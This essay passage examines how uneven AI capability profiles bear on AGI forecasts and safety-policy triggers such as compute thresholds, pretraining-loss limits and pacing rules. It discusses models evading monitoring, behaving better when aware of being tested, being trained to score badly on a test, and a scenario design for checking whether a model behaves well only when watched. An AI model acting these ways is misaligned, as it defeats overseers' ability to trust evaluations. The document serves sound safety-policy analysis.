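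The comparison with impairment is limited because blind people generally know that they cannot see, and they ask for help or find another method. The models in *MIRAGE* described missing images confidently and in detail, which is closer to blindness without awareness of it, a rare condition that Duffy also mentions. A system that recognises its gaps and works around them has a better claim to general intelligence than one that has the same scores but doesn't do this.

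The other limit is that several gaps together may rule out general intelligence even if each alone would not. A person who is blind is generally intelligent, and so is a person who cannot form new memories, but a system that cannot see reliably, form new memories, or keep track of who believes what may not be. The assessor therefore has to judge the whole profile after testing the gaps one at a time.

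## Using profiles in forecasts

A forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year needs a rule for deciding whether it came true, but some prominent forecasts have none. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean blog post, points out that the *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own predictions a year later, and it judges a prediction with several conditions on all of them. Of its ten predictions for the previous year, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. Nobody can grade "AGI 2027" this way until someone writes down its conditions.

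### How a forecasting site settles the question

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, has two well-known questions that do state their conditions. The harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2023). To settle either question, one system has to meet every condition in its column:

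| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize in a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American school exam | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in every subject |
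| Programming | None | Solve 90% of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

The easier conditions are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person. The harder ones need only be achievable by some people, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. Metaculus says, in a passage quoted in Matuschak's notes, that a "unified" system could, for instance, report its progress and identify objects while assembling the model. So a developer can't simply bundle a chatbot with a separate robot program. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers settles the question. If people dispute the result, the question's author and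 two AI experts vote on it.

A system has to meet every condition, so its worst result decides the outcome. A language model could pass the conversation, exam and programming tests and also prove new theorems, but the harder question would stay open because the model can't build the car. The exam condition requires both a minimum average and a minimum score in each subject, so a system that averages 93% still fails if it gets 70% in one subject.

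A system can also fail on a technicality. The easier question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more. Such a model might do research-level mathematics and still not meet the SAT requirement.

### How one requirement can move the date by years

A system meets all the conditions only when it meets the last one. Suppose, using invented dates, that it passes the exam and programming tests in 2026, the conversation test in 2027 and the model car assembly test in 2033. The answer to the question is then 2033, but it would have been 2027 without the assembly test.

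Uncertainty pushes the date back further. If two unrelated conditions remain and each has a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that both are met by then is only 25%. The median date for meeting both is therefore later than the median date for each condition alone.

In February 2025, the median forecast on the harder question was April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By October it had moved to June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. In March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Each forecaster gives one date for the whole set of conditions, so these figures can't show whether forecasters had become more pessimistic about robots, conversation or something else.

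Definitions have an even larger effect in surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published in April by the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Lee reports a median date of 2050 for AGI from LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in spring 2026. LEAP defined AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what people cost.

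Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting sites probably produce earlier dates than surveys because a question with checkable conditions has a narrower target. That is plausible for conditions such as exams. But a condition such as assembling a model car can make the date later, since a system might do most office work long before it can assemble the car.

### Is there anything to forecast?

The RAND review's chapter on the limits of forecasting discusses the objection that asking when AGI will arrive may be the wrong question if a system's abilities stay uneven. There would then be no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine the separate ones. Language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed and checked the work.

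Sarma and colleagues reply that AGI is still a coherent target if it means performing all tasks at the level of human experts, and that a jagged system hasn't reached it yet. But they concede that jaggedness makes progress hard to interpret. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%.

Two invented systems show the difference. Both are ahead of people in eight of ten domains.

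| System | Points behind people in the other two domains | Recent improvement in those domains | Time to catch up at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 6 | 12 points a year | 6 months |
| B | 5 and 60 | 5 points a year | 12 years |

A forecaster who knew only the 80% figure would give both systems the same date. A capability profile shows the size of each gap, and a series of profiles shows the trend. The last column is still only a rough guide, because gaps don't close at a steady rate. The best BabyVision score, for example, rose by about 40 points in six months, with help from code.

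The reply makes the definition coherent, but a forecast based on it may still not be very useful, because AI could fall short of "all tasks at expert level" for years while changing most occupations. The review recommends tracking several abilities and forecasting milestones six to 24 months ahead, so that forecasters can be graded and learn from their mistakes.

### Forecasts tied to a consequence

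Another approach is to forecast when AI will be able to replace people in a particular kind of work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this for AI research. The first definition below comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the others come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Definition |
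|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |

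The definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher handles jaggedness well because a weakness counts only as far as it harms the research, so nobody has to list abilities or decide how to weight them. The company would keep its human researchers if AI couldn't do some essential step, since a team without people would then achieve little, but it probably wouldn't care if AI miscounted apples in photographs.

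The definition has drawbacks too. Companies are unlikely ever to face this choice, so someone has to judge what they would do. The definition also compares an all-AI team with an all-human team, but a mixed team might do better than either, so people could still be useful to AI research after the milestone. The third milestone, like other broad definitions of AGI, leaves open what "virtually all tasks" includes.

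In November 2026, every forecaster in the update predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The new forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a pause in 2027 would not prove them wrong.

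Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", or judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that AI companies' staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
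| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match the current estimated speed-up | February 2027 |

These methods aren't independent, since several rely on the same recent acceleration at AI companies. The biggest influence on the forecast was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had therefore multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Their earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

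According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that AI was improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The study was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up may also be smaller for research with unclear goals. A profile with separate rows for clearly defined tasks and for choosing what to research would help show whether the forecast depends too heavily on the abilities where AI is stronger.

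The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to the RAND review, Kokotajlo's date had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their *AI 2027* scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The result depended on how they combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%.

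Other experts still disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions ranging from the doubts of many sceptics to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI might take over within six to 12 months.

### A jagged profile within one occupation

Abilities can be uneven even within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", measures how AI agents do on tasks that the company's own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help:

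| Task | Period in 2026 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models and serves them to users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |
| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | March, then October | 23%, then 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | March, then October | 13%, then 35% |

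A single figure for "AI research" would hide the difference between the first two rows. The trends in the last two rows are uncertain, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

### How a weak step holds back a whole process

If a project needs one task of each of the first two kinds, and success at one doesn't affect success at the other, an agent would complete both without help about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). A single weak step can ruin a process even when the rest goes well. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an AI model that ran a small shop at Anthropic and sometimes invented the address where customers should send payment, so it could not receive the money.

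When people can do the weak step, the process still works, but they limit its speed. If AI takes over a share *a* of the working time and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
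| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the whole process would be only five times as fast. The remaining 20% therefore matters much more to a forecast of very rapid progress than to a forecast that AI will be useful.

People can make up for a gap in an AI's abilities when they can separate the weak step from the rest, notice when it goes wrong, and keep up with the volume of work. In an example from The Rundown AI, Anthropic's Claude diagnoses, repairs and tests a broken pipeline, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the repair. By Anthropic's estimate, the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task under human supervision, so people may have been covering for its weaknesses.

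Checking results can become the slow step. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. As agents produce more results, people will need more time to check them unless they can automate the checking too.

Software tools can make up for a weak ability if they work under the same conditions as the task. A program that counts dots in clean images may miscount items on a crowded shelf. For each weak ability in a profile, a forecaster should ask who or what else could do that step, how quickly and how reliably. If people can do the step, the weakness may delay full automation by years but have much less effect on when AI starts to speed up the work.

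### What children's tasks add to a forecast

Children's tasks are most useful for forecasting work that depends on the same abilities at every step. A robot that builds a model car has to count screws, recognise a part from another angle and remember a part hidden under another. If the AI that controls the robot fails tests of these abilities, even with the tools it would have on the job, a forecaster should expect the robot to struggle. The forecaster can check this by finding the first mistake in each failed attempt. Better object tracking should bring forward the date when the robot can do the job if most of these mistakes involve losing track of parts, but it won't help much if the robot mostly drops them.

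Passing the children's tasks would be weaker evidence that the robot is ready, because tests with pictures don't measure grip, balance or force. For instance, a counting test could hardly have predicted that every model in the October 2026 robot experiments would fail the same sitting tasks.

The same tasks can mislead someone forecasting AI research or mathematics, where most of the work is in text and code. A forecaster who expected AI to master children's tasks before proving important theorems would have been wrong. Children's tasks can also mislead forecasts for several years ahead when the gap is closing quickly.

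Exploration may be an exception. Researchers interviewed for OpenAI's report still criticised the agents' research judgement. If Alison Gopnik is right that children are especially good at exploring, tests of how they decide what to investigate could be relevant to AI research. But someone would first have to show that a model's score on such a test predicts how well it does research.

### Turning one question into several

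Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's loosely worded forecast of "powerful AI" so that it can be proved true or false, and sets out what would have to happen earlier for the forecast to be likely. A forecaster can do the same with "Will we have AGI by the end of 2030?" by asking about separate abilities. The probabilities below are invented.

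| By the end of 2030, will an AI system be able to… | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| complete 80% of software projects that take a skilled engineer a month, without help? | 90% |
| match specialists at 90% of a published list of office tasks, at no greater cost? | 70% |
| learn a company's new procedure and still follow it a month later, without notes? | 60% |
| use a robot to assemble an unfamiliar model from printed instructions, in a new room? | 35% |
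| **All four, with different systems allowed** | 28% |
| **All four, in a single system** | 22% |

These questions are about what AI can do, so forecasts about its use need separate dates. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because companies can take years to adopt a new technology.

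Multiplying the four separate probabilities gives 13%, less than half of the 28% in the table. Multiplication would be correct only if success on one question told us nothing about the others. In reality, more computing power or a better training method could help with all four, and a slowdown could hurt them all. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the four results are unrelated within each scenario:

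| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| Office tasks | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| Learning a procedure | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Robot assembly | 65% | 5% | 35% |
| All four | 54% | 0.6% | 28% |

Within each scenario, multiplying the four probabilities is correct, and averaging the two results gives 28%. However closely the abilities are linked, the chance of all four can't exceed 35%, which is the chance of the least likely one. The chance that a single system has all four is even lower, because different companies might solve different problems.

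Separate questions also show how likely AI is to meet some conditions but not others. In this example, AI has a 47% chance of meeting the first three conditions, and a 20% chance of meeting those three but not the robot condition. In that second case, AI could do most office work and long software projects, but the answer to a single question requiring all four abilities would be only that AGI had not arrived.

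## Using profiles in safety policy

Every safety rule needs a trigger, the fact about an AI system that brings the rule into force. Most rules depend on how much computing power a developer used in training, or on whether a system can do something specific and dangerous. Very few rules use general intelligence as the trigger.

### What existing rules depend on

| Trigger | Where it appears | What follows |
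|---|---|---|
| AGI | OpenAI's charter (2018) | OpenAI helps a rival project instead of competing with it |
| AGI | OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as revised in October 2025 | Some of Microsoft's rights end |
| Breadth and training compute | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks |
| Training compute | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, above 10²⁶ operations | Safety and disclosure duties |
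| Specific dangerous capabilities | Frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Stronger safeguards, or a delay |
| A jump in capability | A US law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A wait before the model helps build its successor |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so the promise depends on a forecast as well as a definition.

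More money depended on the definition in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 version, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until a panel of independent experts verified OpenAI's claim that it had reached AGI. The companies have since revised the deal. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported in July that Microsoft had given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models. Anyone who cites the AGI clause should first check that it is still in the contract.

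The EU AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, so the Act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold to the systemic-risk category, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users.

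In company frameworks, by contrast, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

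Uneven abilities cause few problems for the rules already in force, because almost none of them depend on whether a system is AGI. But single cutoffs are still common. The compute thresholds are one example, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed another cutoff, based on a measure of general intelligence.

### The case against one threshold

A system can be dangerous in one field and weak in many others. Suppose a model finds and exploits software flaws as well as the best human experts but can't remember last week's instructions. If AGI requires a minimum level in every ability, the model's poor memory disqualifies it, but a criminal could already use it to attack a hospital.

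An average score can also hide a sharp rise in one dangerous ability. If a score covers ten equally weighted abilities, and skill at cyberattacks rises from 50% to 100% while the other nine stay the same, the average rises by only 5 points. Morris and colleagues expect that systems that are strong enough in a few abilities could transform parts of society long before any system reaches AGI.

Compute thresholds can also miss dangerous systems. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models fall below the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. California's law also places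 duties on any developer that has trained one model above the threshold, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily escape it. However, the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover a model below the threshold. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked since June for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵.

### The case for one threshold

A single threshold is simple, and it leaves a company less room to argue about whether a model has crossed it than tests for specific dangers do, since a developer can always object that a test was unrealistic. In its 2025 request for research proposals on testing AI, Open Philanthropy made the related point that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" only work if the tests are accurate.

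Accurate tests of the most capable models are becoming harder to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some limit. A test can't show this once models get nearly everything right. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR has the same problem testing the abilities that matter for AI research.

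The best argument for a general measure is that a list of dangers includes only those somebody has thought of. Morris and colleagues suggest that a rising floor could give early warning of the others. Planning a biological attack takes reasoning and organisation as well as biology, so a system that gets better at everything may become capable of harm nobody has tested for. This is plausible, but it only supports using a general measure as a signal to look for more dangers. It doesn't justify ignoring a danger that a specific test has already found.

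### OpenAI's proposal to use pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a general measure that doesn't rely on benchmarks. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it gets rewards for doing things such as solving problems and writing working code. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

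loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He thinks loss could serve as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". He expects new transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November.

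That limit may be close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take almost a year and a half at the old rate and two and a half months at the new one.

The formula is hard to apply across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. In an invented example, two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, so only the second crosses a limit of 0.70. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if both companies used the same text.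 But OpenAI measures its loss on its own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor way to set a limit. He mainly objects that it can't measure anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from his article. The last column is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

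| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had an identical loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index.

He also objects that a developer could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how it runs the last part of pretraining. Customers pay for ability rather than a low loss, so a company that made its finished model score badly on a broad index would usually harm its own product.

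Finally, a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one can reward bad behaviour. He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the second stage together, where a lower score means less misbehaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misbehaviour score |
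|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan rightly calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being in a test, and that may be why it behaved better. OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes that reasoning harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well.

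His first objection is the strongest, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 show that loss can't be the only limit. But a capability index is also a single number. It hides weaknesses that all models share, and it can give the same score to a model that is good at hacking and one that is good at mathematics. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability after training alongside three other things: pretraining loss as an early warning, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these four measures form a small capability profile, chosen because they bear on one particular danger.

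### What "significantly greater capabilities" has to mean

Kaplan worries about AI that builds its own successors without people understanding or directing the process. To address this, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit as one of five principles for a US law. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators placed inside companies, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Amodei does not want a general pause. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed.

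Under the speed limit, a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. To apply this, a regulator would have to decide what to measure, which earlier model to compare with, and how large a gain counts. Kaplan's index scores show how much the second choice matters. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3. Suppose the rule requires a wait after any gain of 5 points or more (the margin is invented):

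| Compared with | Score | Gain | Wait required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best released model, Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 6.9 | Yes |
| The internal model from September | 181.8 | 4.5 | No |
| The internal model from August | 175.8 | 10.5 | Yes |

If the rule compares each model with the one just before it, a developer could improve its models by 4.5 points every two months and never have to wait. Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period would prevent this.

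Because abilities are uneven, the choice of measure matters just as much. Suppose an index averages five abilities, and one new model gains 5 points on each while another gains 25 points on AI research and nothing on the rest. Both gain 5 points on the index, but the second is far more likely to speed up development of the next model. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on Epoch's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own research work. For this rule, "significantly greater" should therefore mean greater at the tasks involved in building AI, with the general index as a backstop in case the list of tasks is incomplete.

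Those tasks are hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking AI's share of the company's research, people's ability to oversee AI agents, and the allocation of computing power. Outsiders need access to check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen all of it.

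Anthropic has already promised a shorter wait, covering the first 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A jagged model could meet that description because it sets a record in one ability, or fail to meet it because its average is lower than a rival's. Häggström considers 14 days far too short.

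Estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) suggest that the delays would be modest.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 126 days |

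Both use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither is independent evidence for the other. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one. Lifland also generously assumes that every small improvement triggers a wait. If only large jumps did, the delay would probably be shorter. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would avoid the need to define a jump in capability.

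### Do gaps make a system safer?

Morris and colleagues offer two opposing hypotheses about how uneven abilities affect safety. A system that is superb at coding or science but has little sense of context may pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the damage, which they call the "Golem Problem". But a system with many gaps may be unable to carry out a long plan across several fields without people's help, making it less likely to escape human control. They present no data for either hypothesis and call for research.

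Both could be right, because the first concerns accidents and misuse, and the second concerns a system acting alone. There is some evidence of the kind of failure the first describes, such as the AI shopkeeper's invented payment addresses and the imaginary images in *MIRAGE*. But these cases don't show that an uneven system has more accidents than an even one with the same average. Neither does Kaplan's audit, which compared models by the strength of their pretraining and didn't measure unevenness.

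As for the second hypothesis, people still fill the gaps in AI research, though Claude's growing share of the work at Anthropic suggests that this dependence is shrinking. Software can also fill gaps. And dependence on people offers no protection when the person filling the gap is an attacker, who could, for example, supply the common sense for a cyberattack and let the model write the code.

A good test would compare systems with similar averages but different profiles, and record whether their accidents involved abilities already known to be weak. Until someone runs such a test, policymakers should not treat jaggedness as a reason to relax safeguards. The jaggedness index would be an especially poor basis for relaxing them, because a system that is bad at planning can have the same score as one that is bad at judging consequences.

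### What children's tasks can add

Tasks designed for children are useful in a safety assessment when the lack of a basic ability could cause an accident. If a warehouse robot loses track of people who walk behind a shelf, it may drive into them when they come out. Tests of object permanence, repeated with the robot's own cameras and software, could find that fault before anyone gets hurt.

False-belief tests are relevant to monitoring because it is easier to hide something from a supervisor if you know what they can see and what they believe. A model that passes is therefore worth testing for the ability to evade monitoring, which is on Kaplan's list, though passing doesn't show that it would try. A model that fails might still be able to evade monitoring, because it could learn in training that some action avoids a penalty without any general grasp of other people's beliefs.

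The design of the experiments may be more valuable than the tasks themselves. An assessor could write two versions of a scenario that differ only in whether they say a monitor is working or switched off. If a model behaves well only when told the monitor is working, its good behaviour in ordinary tests is weak evidence of how it will behave unwatched.

What children's tasks can't do is show that a system is harmless. To argue from a failure to safety, an assessor has to establish all of the following:

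- The harm can't happen without the ability that the system lacks.
- The failure persists with good prompts, several attempts and the tools an attacker would have.
- No person or program could supply the missing ability.

A cyberattack takes place in text and code, so miscounting apples in a photograph meets none of these conditions. Even if the mistake looks childish, the model's score on that task is irrelevant to the risk of a cyberattack.

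The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct method, the threat simulation. For a biological weapon, researchers could ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without. The comparison includes any help the novices give the model, so a gap in the model's abilities affects the result only if it hinders them.

Even then, a result of "no significant effect" needs care. Suppose 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 40 succeed with it (invented figures). The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +19. This result is still compatible with the model raising the success rate from 10% to nearly 30%. A framework that relies on upper limits should use the 19-point increase.

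### A rule that combines a floor with danger thresholds

Morris and colleagues recommend tracking both the floor and the peaks. They don't turn this into a rule, but one could work as follows:

1. For cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI research, assessors test the system with the tools and human help that it would have in practice. If the upper end of the confidence interval for any danger crosses a set line, the developer must apply the safeguards for that danger.
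2. Assessors also compare the system with adults on the abilities it would need to work alone on a computer for weeks: planning, learning and remembering, tracking what other people know, and noticing its own mistakes. If its weakest result reaches the adult median, the developer must search for dangers that aren't on the list and monitor the system more closely.
3. A low score in one part never cancels a requirement in the other.
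4. The developer repeats the tests whenever the model or its tools change substantially.

Here is how the rule would treat four invented systems:

| System | Weakest ability, as a percentile of adults | Danger lines crossed | Floor alone requires | Danger lines alone require | Combined rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist hacker | 8th | Cyberattacks | Nothing | Cyber safeguards | Cyber safeguards |
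| Broad assistant | 55th | None | Wider search, closer monitoring | Nothing | Wider search, closer monitoring |
| Broad AI researcher | 60th | AI research | Wider search, closer monitoring | Research safeguards | All three |
| Simple chatbot | 8th | None | Nothing | Nothing | Routine retesting |

The floor excludes counting objects in photographs because a system can work alone on a computer without that ability. Including it could also keep the measured floor low for years, even as planning and memory improved. A rule for household robots would need a different list that includes object permanence and counting.

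Because a minimum score is so sensitive to measurement error, the rule should treat an ability as having reached the threshold unless the test shows with reasonable confidence that it hasn't. This will cause some false alarms. If three danger tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 14%. After a false alarm, the developer would have to run a larger test.

Kaplan's point about easy ways to look worse applies here too. A developer could avoid the second requirement by leaving one of the four abilities weak, or by training the model to do badly on the test for it. The floor is harder to game if it consists of abilities that customers want, such as remembering instructions, because a company that kept one of them weak would lose business.
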